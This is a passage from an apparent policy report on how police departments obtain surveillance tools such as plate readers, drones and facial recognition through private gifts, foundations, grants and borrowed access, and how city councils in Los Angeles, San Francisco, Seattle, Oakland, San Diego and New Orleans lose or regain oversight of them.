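More recent gifts in Los Angeles did go to the council. On September 10, 2025, the Los Angeles City Council (2025) voted 10–3 to accept license plate readers from the police foundation for the West Los Angeles area. At the same meeting, it accepted donated licenses for Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The following January, the Los Angeles City Council (2026) voted 10–4 to accept plate readers for the Wilshire area. Councilwoman Nithya Raman supported the first set of readers but opposed the second.

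The Wilshire plate readers were worth only $35,000, according to the Los Angeles City Council's *Public Safety Committee Report* (2025). A police purchase at that price would not have reached the council under any of the contract limits that Duchicela and colleagues listed. Los Angeles sets its threshold for gifts so low that a donated tool can get a public vote when a cheap purchase might not, which complicates the idea that gifts avoid scrutiny. However, the vote can come before some of the public has responded. The Los Feliz Neighborhood Council's *Community Impact Statement* (2025) opposed the West Los Angeles donation because of how the LAPD had shared plate data, but it is dated September 23, thirteen days after the City Council accepted the donation.

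The largest of these gifts was for drones that fly to emergency calls. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Donation Valued at $2,100,000.00 from the Los Angeles Police Foundation* (2026) includes department memos that describe how the gift developed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Police begin a pilot with drones from several vendors |
| December 8, 2025 | The department's Office of Operations names Skydio as the best vendor and requests a $2.1 million donation |
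| January 5, 2026 | The foundation receives the application |
| January 16, 2026 | The foundation approves it |
| February 10, 2026 | The police commission approves the gift |
| February 25, 2026 | The mayor's office sends it to the council |
| March 25, 2026 | The council's Public Safety Committee backs it, 5–0 |

The foundation approved the money in 11 days. The mayor's office sent the gift to the council 11 weeks after the police chose Skydio. By then, the police had also decided where to base the drones. CBS News' *LAPD receives $2.1 million donation to expand drone program* reported 23 proposed docking stations, some on police buildings and others at private sites such as the Grove, a shopping center. The department had not hidden the program. Several council offices had shown interest in contributing money, but none had committed any, and the LAPD had a public website that logged each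 flight and its path.

When the gift came before the police commission, members asked who would control the footage. An officer answered, "We are in complete control of that data", according to the local news site LA Local (2026). That may have been true of the LAPD's own system, but San Francisco's police, who also use Skydio, had posted a shareable link to their drone feeds on the open internet in December 2025. The link let two security researchers watch five of the city's drones live, according to a WIRED investigation recounted in 48 Hills' *Billionaire Chris Larsen gifts more millions to SF's growing surveillance state* (2026). The feeds had been accessible for more than seven months. The exposure resulted from how the police used the software, which a use policy could address.

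In March, the Public Safety Committee recommended that the council accept the drone gift and thank the donor. It attached no conditions, according to the Los Angeles City Council's *Public Safety Committee Report* (2026), and neither of the two city offices that normally analyze spending had completed a financial analysis. The Echo Park Neighborhood Council filed an objection. Even Hugo Soto-Martinez, who had voted against both sets of donated plate readers, voted yes. The proposal then went to the full council.

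A financial analysis would have been useful because the gift came with a future cost. The drones, docking stations and installation cost $3.9 million under a three-year contract for equipment, warranty and service. A $1.8 million retail theft grant covered part of it, and the foundation paid the rest. According to the police memo, the department intends to ask for money from the city budget before the contract ends. So a council that accepts the drones for free can expect a request for public money once they are part of everyday policing.

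The police are already building a case for that request. In the program's first year, the LAPD sent out drones more than 9,800 times, and the drones arrived before patrol officers 73 percent of the time (Garcia, 2026, *LAPD drone program assisting in pursuits, locating missing persons*). These figures are good evidence that drones are fast, but they don't show whether drones are worth their cost compared with other things the city could buy, because no one has yet had to make that comparison in a budget.

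In principle, the council could have refused the gift or accepted it only with limits on flights or footage. But refusing a gift doesn't free up money for anything else, whereas rejecting a $2.1 million purchase would have left that sum for streetlights or more detectives. The council would also have struggled to replace Skydio with another company without sending the police back to the foundation, because the department had already tested the vendors, chosen Skydio and calculated the donation from its prices.

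A city council can also choose the product and accept the money in the same vote. In December 2025, the Fresno City Council (2025) had an item on its agenda to buy a drone from Axon without competitive bidding and to accept up to $205,000 for it from the Fresno Police Chief's Foundation, paid over four years. The donation was for that purchase, so a council member who wanted a drone from another supplier would have had to risk the donation.

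City money has also gone to the police foundation. LAist, a Los Angeles public radio newsroom, reported that the city council had approved a transfer of $114,000 to the foundation to buy and install Flock Safety plate readers in Cheviot Hills. The council voted on the money, but the foundation, a private charity, was to make the purchase, and residents chose the vendor. A representative said they had picked Flock for its "stellar" reputation.

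### San Francisco's real-time crime center

San Francisco's gifts are bigger and come mostly from one person. Chris Larsen, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple Labs, created the San Francisco Police Community Foundation in 2023. In 2025, the foundation and Ripple offered the police almost $9.4 million in equipment, services, money and office space for the city's real-time crime center, called the Real Time Investigation Center. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the package included 12 drones and a rent-free sublease on 14,000 square feet of downtown offices that Ripple no longer used.

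Before he helped pay for the police technology, Larsen also put $250,000 into the campaign for Proposition E, a 2024 ballot measure that loosened the city's rules on police surveillance. Voters approved the measure, and he was not on the foundation's board, but few residents could have that much influence over the technology their police use.

The police commission, the Board of Supervisors (San Francisco's council) and the mayor all approved the 2025 gift, EFF reported. As proposed, the ordinance before the supervisors also waived competitive bidding when the police bought equipment or services with the foundation's money, and it authorized the police to accept future donations from the foundation. The supervisors could therefore weaken a control on purchases they hadn't yet seen in a single vote.

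Kevin Benedicto, a San Francisco police commissioner, welcomed the new technology as long as it came with the oversight the commission had always asked for. A police spokesperson said the center helped officers identify suspects more precisely and avoid stopping innocent people. The proposal credited it with helping in more than 500 arrests. Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at EFF, objected that by taking a rich person's money the city was "relinquishing even the power of the pocketbook". The city could have paid for the center itself, since the mayor had proposed a police budget of nearly $850 million for the year, but the supervisors would have had to put it ahead of other spending.

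In April 2026, the foundation offered another $3 million in cash over three years, with even less decided about how it would be spent. Under the draft resolution in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Accept and Expend Gift*, about $540,000 would go to two drone docking stations and $375,000 to technology for detecting and countering other people's drones. The police could spend the remaining $2,085,000, nearly 70 percent of the total, on almost any hardware, software or investigative equipment for the center in the second and third years. The reason given in the accompanying note is that technology and needs will change over that time. That is a reasonable argument for flexibility, but the supervisors would be voting on this money without knowing which tools it would buy.

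The city's surveillance ordinance could still require a separate vote on some of those tools, but Proposition E exempts police use of drones from it. The vote on the gift therefore matters more for drones, because the supervisors may have few other chances to set limits. City officials would also be accepting the gift while the foundation was still expecting some of the donations that the offer depended on.

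The center's location adds to its dependence on the donor. The foundation's letter says the money is for the center at 315 Montgomery Street, the address of Ripple's offices. The new gift covers three years, but the rent-free sublease there was due to end at the close of 2026. Whoever pays the rent after the sublease ends, moving the center would mean leaving offices that the police chose partly for their power supply and internet connections.

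The police commission approved the $3 million on July 15, 2026, and the supervisors were due to vote the following week. By then the supervisors had reasons to look closely at how the center handled data. Besides the leaked drone feeds, 48 Hills reported that a police audit had found 299 illegal searches of the city's license plate data in one year. The donations didn't cause either problem, but supervisors would normally ask about both before giving a program more money. A gift makes those questions easier to skip because the money doesn't come from the city's budget.

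### A donation that a council office refused

In Los Angeles, one council office turned down a gift before the equipment was in place. The LAPD planned to put 18 cameras along Western Avenue, a busy street through Koreatown. The cameras would combine live video with license plate recognition, and police said they would help fight human trafficking, according to LA Local (2026). The captain who oversaw the area would not tell LA Local who the vendor was or what the system would cost. She said it was part of a pilot and that the department would release nothing more until the contracts were final.

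The donor turned out to be Axon. *LAPD's plan to install license plate readers on Western Avenue hits roadblock* (Kang, 2026) reported that the office for Council District 13, which Soto-Martinez represents, declined the company's plate readers in November 2026. Donating more cameras would have been a small expense for Axon, which already had a large new contract with the LAPD.

Soto-Martinez's office went on to consider cameras that would not read license plates, according to a story republished by LAist. He had lost both council votes on donated plate readers and, in October, had failed to stop Axon's free trial. This time his office said no before the cameras were installed, and could look for a different product instead of only voting on the one the police and donor had chosen.

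## How do federal and state grants weaken local scrutiny?

A legislature has already voted on grant money, unlike a donor's money. Congress or a state legislature funds a program with a broad purpose, such as preventing terrorism or car theft, and a city council then usually votes to accept the city's share. A police department that buys cameras with a grant therefore formally answers to two sets of elected representatives, while a department that takes a free trial may answer to none. But Congress or the state legislature votes before anyone knows which city will buy what. The city loses the money if the council votes no, and council members sometimes don't know what the police plan to buy with it.

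### From Congress to a police department

The clearest federal example is the Homeland Security Grant Program, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026) allows only one agency in each state or territory to apply. That agency then passes the money to counties, cities and other local bodies in smaller grants called *subawards*. For 2026, states had one month to apply, from June 24 to July 24, and recipients have until August 2029 to spend the money. Cities do not have to contribute their own money.

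Grant money can pass through several levels of government before it is spent. *Federal Funding of Local Surveillance* (2024), a factsheet from the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes this funding, describes state agencies passing money to counties, which then sign contracts with cities and police agencies. In large urban areas, committees of police and fire agencies oversee part of the spending. According to the ACLU, San Diego's committee had spent more than $200 million by December 2020 on equipment such as facial recognition, license plate readers, drones and armored vehicles without informing or involving the public. That total includes a lot of equipment other than surveillance tools, so it doesn't show how much went to AI.

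A council can lose control at several points. If a regional committee buys a tool and shares it with local police, no council may get a vote. If the police describe a grant only as money for training or port security, council members vote on the money but not the tool. Staff may also settle on a vendor and a price while preparing the application, so the council votes after the terms are fixed. If nobody has to write rules before the police start using a tool, the council may end up debating those rules after the tool is in use. Federal law did little to prevent any of this when Crump studied it, because none of the statutes or regulations behind the grants in her three cases required local elected officials to take part.

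### The main programs and their recent changes

Several federal and state programs can pay for police surveillance. The table gives recent sums for five of them.

| Program | Run by | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Area Security Initiative | FEMA | $584.25 million nationally in 2026 |
| State Homeland Security Program | FEMA | $394.25 million nationally in 2026 |
| Operation Stonegarden (border areas) | FEMA | $85.5 million nationally in 2026 |
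| Counter-drone grants | FEMA | $500 million in total |
| Organized Retail Theft Prevention Grant Program | California | About $23.7 million to Fresno, 2023–2027 |

The first three make up the Homeland Security Grant Program. The Urban Area Security Initiative funds cities that FEMA considers at high risk of terrorism, while the State Homeland Security Program funds every state. Projects under either must have a clear connection to terrorism, and states must set aside at least 35 percent of the money for law enforcement work to prevent it. Agencies can easily show that connection for surveillance equipment, which can also be used to investigate ordinary crimes such as car theft. EFF reported that police in Santa Cruz, California, sought State Homeland Security money for Flock license plate readers at the city's entrances and exits.

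The Justice Department's main program is the Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (Byrne JAG). Crump put its awards at nearly $3.8 billion between 2003 and 2014. It is one of the few programs with published figures on purchases. In its 2012 program year, 113 state and local governments used it to buy license plate readers. The money can also pay to maintain existing systems. MLive reporter Kukulka described a $40,174 Byrne JAG award that the city council in Jackson, Michigan, approved for the upkeep of plate readers that had been running since 2022.

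State programs follow the same pattern. California's legislature created its retail theft grants in the 2022 state budget, and Fresno's council accepted the city's award in December 2023, according to the City of Fresno. In November 2024, City of Fresno's *Approve a Third Amendment to the Flock Safety Master Service Agreement* (2024) asked for another $136,500, which would bring the total to about $1.67 million, and added the public utilities department to the subscription. The whole agreement was worth less than a tenth of the grant, so a council member who supported the grant had not necessarily thought much about plate readers. However, the Flock agreement came to the council for a separate vote after it accepted the grant.

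The federal programs changed substantially in 2025 and 2026. FEMA's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems Grant Program Notice of Funding Opportunity for Fiscal Year* (2025) announced a new counter-drone program under that year's One Big Beautiful Bill Act. For the 2026 homeland security grants, DHS urged state agencies to collect as little information as possible from local applicants. This will help small towns with few staff. But a grant application is one of the few documents in which a police department has to explain what it wants and why, so shorter applications give councils less to review.

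DHS also made border enforcement a priority and withheld 20 percent of each state's award until the state proved it had met election security requirements. In July 2026, half the states sued over election and immigration demands, as CBS News reported in *25 states sue FEMA and DHS, accusing Trump administration of withholding funding* (2026). On November 9, a federal court in Rhode Island enforced an earlier ruling against the immigration conditions, according to *Attorney General Bonta Blocks Trump Administration’s Latest Attempt to Impose Unlawful Immigration* (2026), a press release from the California attorney general, who helped bring the case.

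Federal grants have become less dependable. *DHS Grants*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Department of Homeland Security's pauses and terminations of grants since early 2025 had disrupted some of the activities the grants paid for. If a council expects federal money to cover a subscription, the city may have to pay for it sooner than planned.

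### Seattle's drone and its waterfront cameras

Seattle's police bought the drone mentioned earlier with a little over 2 percent of an Urban Area Security Initiative grant that the council had accepted for training first responders. The drone weighed just over two pounds, flew for about ten minutes and was loud. Crump found it hard to see it as either a threat to civil liberties or a great help to the police.

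The council learned of the drones indirectly. In January 2012, EFF sued the Federal Aviation Administration for records of drone flights in the United States, and a few months later the agency released a list of authorized users that included the Seattle police. Council member Nick Licata recalled finding drones on a committee table and being told that the council had approved them two years earlier. "We didn't even know we owned drones," he said. Local reporters had covered the drones about a year before, but the stories seem to have gone unnoticed.

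Seattle's police chief agreed to write a policy for the drone but did not mention showing it to the council. At a public open house, residents shouted insults at officers. Some pointed out that the police could rewrite their own policy at any time, so a council member proposed binding limits. The mayor ended the program in February 2013, calling it a distraction from more important police work. The following year, the city gave the drone to Los Angeles, where public opposition also kept it from flying.

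A second federal grant caused trouble in Seattle at about the same time, even though the council had voted on the project itself. In 2011 DHS awarded the city nearly $5 million from its Port Security Grant Program for a *mesh network*, a set of linked wireless transmitters. It would let first responders communicate if the phone network failed and carry video from 30 new surveillance cameras. Police told the council that the cameras would watch port facilities and the shoreline, and in May 2012 the council unanimously accepted the money. The police then also put cameras in parts of downtown where many people lived and there were no port facilities.

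Bruce Harrell, who chaired the public safety committee and usually supported the police, said he would have liked to have that conversation when the council approved the grants. In February 2013, the mayor said he wanted the network to stay off until the public had discussed it. Reporters later found that it could also track anyone carrying a Wi-Fi device, which ended the project. Ed Murray, the next mayor, thought the city had a habit of pursuing federal grants without first deciding whether it wanted the equipment.

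The council accepted the money for the drone without the drone ever coming up. It knew about the cameras when it voted, but the police had left out where some of them would go, so council members did not fully understand the project. A rule requiring a separate vote on each tool would have brought the drone to the council's attention, but it would have done little about the cameras unless the police also had to describe them accurately. Seattle's council tried to address both problems in a 2013 surveillance ordinance.

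### Oakland's Domain Awareness Center

Crump concluded that Oakland seems to have proposed its surveillance center because federal administrators of the Port Security Grant Program were giving preference to projects that coordinated security across a region. City staff sent the council a memo about the application in June 2009, three days before the deadline. The memo already described a system that would start with the port and eventually cover the whole city.

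The council accepted the first grant in 2010 with almost no discussion, and staff spent about three years connecting cameras, gunshot detectors and the port's intrusion alarms. In July 2013, staff requested up to $2 million more. They wanted to add cameras from city schools and the state transportation department, and they raised the possibility of adding private cameras.

This time a council member, Dan Kalb, asked whether the cameras were all on port property. Renee Domingo, the city's emergency manager, said the center would also include any cameras the city already had. When Kalb asked whether that meant only cameras near the port, he got no direct answer. The committee approved the money unanimously anyway.

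But members of the public had noticed, and about a dozen people spoke against the center at the next full council meeting. Fifty turned up two weeks later. Crump suspected that Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency, which had begun only weeks before, contributed to the turnout. The council accepted the money but limited the center's data sources and required a privacy policy, as mentioned earlier.

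Staff then had to return to the council several times to replace a contractor they had hired in violation of the city's ban on doing business with companies involved in nuclear weapons. They also went eight months without writing the privacy policy. When the council met in March 2014, 149 people had asked to speak, and nearly all who spoke opposed the center. A closely divided council limited the center to the port. It removed 40 city traffic cameras and the gunshot detectors that were not near the port from the system, and it banned new capabilities and data sharing without its approval. A committee of residents then met dozens of times with staff to write a privacy policy, which the council passed unanimously in June 2015. That committee led to a permanent privacy commission.

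Oakland's council eventually took control, but only nearly five years after its first vote, and it relied on residents who gave up many evenings and weekends to do the work. Crump doubted that many other places had enough such people. The grant also worked against the council because the city could get the money without saying how the police would use the data, so it built the system first and argued about the rules afterward.

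### San Diego's facial recognition

San Diego's grant went to a regional agency rather than a city. In 2007, the Justice Department gave $418,000 from a policing research program to the Automated Regional Justice Information System (ARJIS), which shares data among 82 law enforcement and justice agencies. ARJIS belongs to the San Diego Association of Governments, a planning body for 19 local governments that mostly deals with transportation and housing. Its public meetings had almost no audience.

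ARJIS spent several years choosing a product, consulting the FBI, visiting vendors and asking officers what they needed. An officer on patrol would take someone's picture with a tablet, and within 10 to 15 seconds the software would return up to ten possible matches from the area's police booking photos. The officer could then confirm a match and see the person's criminal history and any warrants. ARJIS appears to have put the system into use in 2011.

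The public found out in November 2013, when EFF and the Center for Investigative Reporting published their findings. By then 25 agencies were using the software, and officers without one of the 178 tablets were emailing photographs to colleagues who had one. Staff had begun to consider running the software on fixed cameras in courthouses and transit stations.

The committee that oversaw ARJIS had six elected members and nine from law enforcement, but a subcommittee of police chiefs, the sheriff and other law enforcement officials made the real decisions. Ron Roberts, a county supervisor on the association's board, said that even a member could not have known what was going on, because the information was buried in the budgets.

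A review led by Mary Sessom, mayor of the nearby city of Lemon Grove, recommended giving elected members a 6–5 majority on the committee. Police chiefs objected, saying they only wanted an equal voice, and the board settled on six votes each. The board also required ARJIS to get its approval before applying for federal grants. In February 2015, the board adopted a policy that limited facial recognition to people whom officers had detained and could not otherwise identify, and to people unable to identify themselves, such as the unconscious or dead. Photographs taken by officers had to be deleted within 24 hours. The system had about 800 registered users then.

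This was the most complete loss of oversight of the three. The money did not have to pass through any city council, and the regional board set written rules only after the system had been in use for more than three years. The rules were fairly strict, but even if facial recognition was a good choice, the problem is that nobody who answered to voters had clearly made it.

Crump picked these three cities because journalists or advocacy groups had already exposed what happened there, and she warned that the cases could not support causal conclusions. They show how a grant can bypass a council, but not how often this happens. Cities where a council asked good questions and accepted a grant without controversy would have been much less likely to make the news.

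### When vendors help with the application

Many police departments have no one whose main job is finding grants, so companies that sell surveillance tools have started to help. Flock offers a grant assistance program with Lexipol, a company that writes policies for police departments. According to EFF, the program helps police find federal and state grants and tailor their applications to license plate readers. Motorola Solutions' *Funding your mission* offers customers similar help from Lexipol with funding for radios, video systems and command centers, and lists Byrne JAG as a possible funding source.

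FireGrantsHelp's *Lexipol Grant Assistance Program*, a page about funding for Lexipol's own policy products, shows what such help can include. Departments get free research into suitable grants, alerts about them and comments on their applications, with no guarantee of success. The same company can therefore help a department find money for cameras and sell it the policy that governs their use.

The firms involved deny that this steers purchases. Police1, a news site for police officers, lists Flock and its rival Leonardo, both makers of plate readers, as sponsors of its grant help, and promises that the help favors no product or vendor. That may well be true of the advice, but Flock benefits whenever a department applies for money for plate readers instead of something else, even if the application doesn't name Flock.

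EFF argues that vendors' help with grant applications lets police chiefs rush new surveillance past residents, councils and procurement rules. It doesn't describe a case in which such an application misled a council, and it is unclear how many grants these programs have produced. The help is also useful to small departments with good reasons for wanting a grant. The risk is greatest when the application becomes the main explanation of why a city needs the tool, because the council may then be reading a case that the seller paid someone to improve.

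### What happens when the grant runs out

A grant usually lasts for a set time, while AI tools tend to come as subscriptions that go on for as long as the police use them. Sumner, a small city in Washington State, bought 12 Flock plate readers with $50,000 from the Washington Auto Theft Prevention Authority, a state body that funds work against car theft. Sumner Police Department's *Flock Safety* explains that the grant covered the first year, including installation, and that the system would cost about $39,000 a year after that. Over five years, the total comes to:

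$50,000 + (4 × $39,000) = $206,000

The grant pays about 24 percent of this, and the city pays the other $156,000. If the city kept the cameras for ten years at the same price, the grant's share would fall to about 12 percent. A council that assumed the cameras were free would have overlooked most of their cost, although Sumner's police did publish both figures.

The yearly bill of $39,000 is also small enough to attract little attention. Among the cities that Duchicela and colleagues compared, eight had a stated limit for council approval, and the bill is below all eight limits. Under rules like these, staff who renewed one year at a time might never need a council vote, as long as the police budget could cover the contract.

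When a renewal does reach the council, it should in one respect be harder for the police to win than the first vote, because the city now has to spend its own money. But the police also have results to cite and officers who rely on the tool, as they would after a free trial. A member who votes no may also be blamed for the next theft that a camera might have helped solve.

A Sumner resident asked on the city's website whether the cameras were worth the cost. The Sumner Police Department answered that in the previous 30 days the cameras had detected 318 vehicles that set off an alert because of a listing in the national system for stolen vehicles and plates. It added that the cameras had helped solve several crimes. This is evidence that the cameras find cars of interest, but it doesn't show how many of those cars the police recovered.

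Some contracts renew without a new decision. In Kent, another Washington city, the first year of Flock service cost $73,767, of which a state grant paid $32,000. The Kent Reporter reported that the contract renews automatically each year unless someone terminates it. The mayor had at least put the system in her budget, so the council could have objected to the spending at the start.

A city can also replace one grant with another. In 2024, City of Everett staff asked the council to vote once to let them apply for $250,000 from the state's auto theft authority and to let the mayor sign the agreement if the money came through. The council also approved a two-year Flock project with about 74 plate readers, costing up to $250,000 a year. Police planned to pay for it with state and federal grants they had already applied for, according to The Daily Herald's *Controversial license plate park cameras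 coming to Everett*.

The next year's money came from the Justice Department, through the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs. City of Everett's *Flock Safety Program Year 2* (2025) lists it for the consent agenda on April 9, 2025, and City of Everett's *Project Safe Neighborhoods Formula Grant* (2025) gives the amount as $253,900, enough to cover a full year at the maximum price. Every council member present voted for it. The next item in the City of Everett's minutes was a proposal to waive competitive bidding and get a Flock drone, free for the first year.

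Everett's council had several chances to say no, so the grants did not bypass it. But two years of grants let it keep the cameras without having to choose between them and another city service. The federal agreement ran until the end of September 2026, and a city in that position eventually has to find another grant, pay for the cameras itself or take them down.

Councils do sometimes cancel cameras that are already running. In February 2026, Lynnwood, near Everett, ended its Flock contract after about four months of use. According to The Daily Herald's *Lynnwood becomes one of the 1st in the state to terminate Flock*, police had found that out-of-state agencies searched the city's data more than 100,000 times during the nine days a nationwide sharing feature was on. At least 16 of those searches were directly related to immigration enforcement. It probably took a scandal of that size to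 overcome the advantage of cameras already in place, and officers had also had little time to come to depend on them.

### Councils that look closely at grants

Many councils vote on grants, and some also vote on the tool. The council in Lake Forest Park, Washington, had a state grant for police pursuit technology on its agenda at meetings in January and March 2024. City of Lake Forest Park's *Authorizing the Mayor to accept the Department of Commerce Pursuit Technology Grant* (2024) shows that members received the state's request for proposals and the draft agreement along with the resolution.

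In Bonney Lake, also in Washington, one resolution covered both a two-year Flock contract and the $179,000 state grant that would pay for all of it, according to the City of Bonney Lake. The police chief had already briefed members at a workshop, according to the city's *City Council Workshop Minutes* (2024). Combining the two means that nobody can accept the money without seeing what it will buy, but it also makes it awkward to take the grant and choose another vendor. This is still a better vote than the one Seattle's council took on its training grant. Councils can also vote no, as Gig Harbor's did in March 2025 when it turned down cameras that a state grant would have covered for a year.

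These examples come from council records, so they lean toward cases in which a council had something to vote on. Even so, they make it hard to argue that grants usually bypass local legislators altogether. The grants in these small Washington cities got fairly ordinary scrutiny compared with the free trials in Denver, where some council members learned of a drone program from a reporter. The more common weakness is probably that a council knows about the grant but approves it quickly, without ever examining the terms closely.

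Supporters of grants can also say that elected representatives have already considered the program, but those representatives are in no position to decide whether Fresno's cameras should cover a particular street or how long Sumner should keep its data. They can judge whether a purpose is good and how much money it should get, as California's legislators did when they decided that retail theft deserved state money, and as Congress does each year when it sets homeland security spending.

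The US Supreme Court has relied on a related argument to explain why Congress may attach conditions to grants but may not order state officials to carry out federal programs. The Court reasoned that a state's residents can always turn the money down, so they still know whom to hold responsible. Crump thought her cases cast doubt on this reasoning, because people can refuse a grant only if they know what it will pay for. In San Diego, she identified three parties that could have written the facial recognition rules: the federal government, which had paid for the system, the regional body that built it, and the police departments that used it. None had put a use policy in writing by the time the press learned of the system.

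## What if another body owns the system and police only use it?

San Diego's police departments used facial recognition software that a regional agency owned, without buying it themselves. Local police get access to other tools in much the same way. A state police force, a regional body or a private nonprofit runs the system, and local officers send it requests, log in to it or get alerts from it on their phones. In Atlanta, for example, the police foundation holds the contract with Flock Safety and lets the city use the cameras, according to Truthout's *A Nashville Proposal Could Outsource Surveillance and Policing to a Nonprofit*.

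Unlike a free trial or a gift, borrowed access may bring no cameras, licenses or documents to sign into the department. The city gets no bill, so rules based on price don't apply, and no property, so rules on gifts don't apply either. If officers sign up one by one, there may not even be an agreement for a city lawyer to read. To cover borrowed access, a council needs a rule about what officers do, whoever owns the tool, and someone has to find out what they are doing. New Orleans has had such a rule since 2020, and its police have used outside facial recognition anyway.

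### Requests to a state fusion center

A *fusion center* is an office where several law enforcement agencies share data and tools. Louisiana's is in the State Police headquarters. New Orleans police had no facial recognition software of their own, so detectives had the state run searches for them. They also had access to facial recognition through the FBI.

The city denied for years that its police used the technology. In November 2020, it told the ACLU of Louisiana, in response to a records request, that the department "does not employ facial recognition software". That was accurate only if "employ" meant having its own copy of the software. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance* reported that the police superintendent at the time, Shaun Ferguson, said he hadn't known about the department's access either, and that the department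 had no policy on it. As with Clearview's free accounts, detectives had adopted a tool without a decision by the council or, apparently, by their own chief.

The council responded by banning facial recognition, along with three other technologies, by 6 votes to 1. City officials could not "obtain, retain, possess, access, sell, or use" it, or use information derived from it. Because the ban covered access and derived information, it applied to software that police used but did not own. A ban on buying the software would have changed nothing. An earlier draft included approval procedures and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system, but the council dropped them.

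The ban lasted about a year and a half. In July 2022, after a rise in homicides and a campaign by the mayor and police leaders, the council voted 5–2 to let police use facial recognition to investigate certain crimes. Two weeks later, it unanimously required the police to report every quarter how often they asked the fusion center for a search and whether an arrest followed. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reported that the draft had also required a judge's approval for each request. The council removed that requirement after the judges objected that nobody had shown them how the technology worked.

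The council got a real vote on the fusion center, but only after years of use. The council had no say over how the state ran its searches, but it could tell its own officers to stop asking for them, and for a time it did.

### How Project NOLA's alerts reached officers

While the council was regulating requests to the state, a private nonprofit called Project NOLA was building a more powerful system. Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded it in 2009. It collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, whose owners pay yearly connection fees. About 200 of the cameras, mostly in and around the French Quarter, can run live facial recognition, which checks passersby's faces against a list of wanted people. Lagarde says he added this in 2022, though other accounts date its use to 2023. New Orleans was the first American city known to have a live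 facial recognition network, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), which carried a report by the national broadcaster NPR.

The network's "hot lists" held about 250 people in December 2025. Lagarde and another supervisor add wanted people after police issue a public alert about them, and Lagarde also adds, on his own initiative, people he suspects of felonies. When a camera finds a possible match, the system alerts Project NOLA's staff. Until April 2025, it also sent the match and its location to New Orleans officers through a phone app. Individual officers downloaded the app and signed up for alerts themselves, Lagarde said in Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). The nonprofit had no formal contract with the city.

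This went well beyond the council's 2022 rules, which let police use facial recognition only as a last resort and only to investigate past crimes. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation* counted at least 34 arrests after the alerts and found that police had reported none of them to the council, in the quarterly reports or elsewhere.

Project NOLA's cameras were public knowledge. The Lens illustrated its story on the 2022 ordinance with a photograph of the nonprofit's control room, and Lagarde says he was also open about the facial recognition. But neither the council nor the public had a contract, budget item or report from which they could have learned what the cameras could now do.

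The city's district attorney, Jason Williams, defended the arrangement by comparing Lagarde to a neighbor who sees a crime from her window and calls the police. The comparison works for the older cameras but is much weaker for facial recognition, because a neighbor can't recognize 250 strangers on 200 street corners or look up where one of them went last week. Project NOLA says it keeps recordings for 30 days, and one officer asked it for video of a robbery suspect from before the robbery. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR he worried that private surveillance could get around the constitutional limits on tracking by police.

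Lagarde thinks his system is more accountable than a city-run one because anyone who hosts a camera can unplug it. Hosts can do that, but most of the people whose faces the cameras scan are passersby without that choice.

### Who could turn it off

The police chief could, at least on paper, stop her own officers from using the system. Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in April 2025 because she thought they might break city law. *The Washington Post* had been asking for records about the alerts since February and published its findings in May. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that the suspension first covered only the police district that includes the French Quarter and reached the rest of the city a few weeks later.

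But Kirkpatrick had no authority over the other agencies that used the network. The Louisiana State Police, who also patrol New Orleans, kept getting alerts, as did federal agencies including the Drug Enforcement Administration and the US Marshals. When ten men escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, the State Police sent Project NOLA their details at 10:35 a.m. The cameras found two of them in the French Quarter less than ten minutes later, which led to one arrest. This is about as strong as evidence for live facial recognition from a single incident can be. It also shows that the cameras were still running live facial recognition on people in the French Quarter after the city's police had officially stopped using it.

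In 2025, two council members, Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas, proposed an ordinance to let police use live facial recognition to search for missing people and investigate 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. Police could have either contracted with Project NOLA or built their own system, under reporting rules and a ban on immigration enforcement. The council postponed the vote several times before Thomas withdrew the proposal, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Kirkpatrick wanted a city-run system because, she told NPR, "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". Sarah Whittington, advocacy director of the ACLU of Louisiana, thought that without a clearer ban the city had "defaulted to a private model".

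Project NOLA could also cut off the police. In September 2025, it ended officers' remote access to its live video after footage of a homicide reached the makers of a television show. It restored access after meetings with police leaders, including one with Kirkpatrick on November 4. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported that the facial recognition alerts were still off. Lagarde's reason for the cutoff, protecting the trust of the people in the videos, was good. But a private citizen had decided whether and when the city's police could watch the cameras live.

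It is less clear how far officers had stopped using the facial recognition. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, written for the ACLU, reported that officers were still emailing Lagarde photographs of suspects to find in November 2025. Matthew Wollenweber, the privacy researcher who obtained the emails through records requests, said the department had never ordered officers to stop. But Project NOLA complained that police requests for footage had fallen by nearly 80 percent since May because supervisors had allegedly threatened officers with discipline, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*.

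These accounts may all be right. Supervisors could have issued warnings without a written order, and the automatic alerts could have stayed off while some officers emailed photographs instead. Stanley's assumption that the use continued into 2026 is reasonable, but the department had released no records from after November that could confirm it.

Wollenweber filed complaints against the officers who had sent the photographs. The department dismissed the complaints, claiming that such a request did not count as a "use" of facial recognition. The city's 2020 denial relied on the same reasoning, that police aren't using the software if someone else runs it. Under that interpretation, even a well-written ban on use would not cover systems run by others.

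Lagarde also told NPR that he still sent New Orleans police "unsolicited" tips when his cameras spotted people he knew they were looking for. The 2020 ordinance had let the city use facial recognition evidence only if the city had neither requested it nor known it was being produced. An unsolicited tip meets the first condition but seems to fail the second, because the police know what Project NOLA does.

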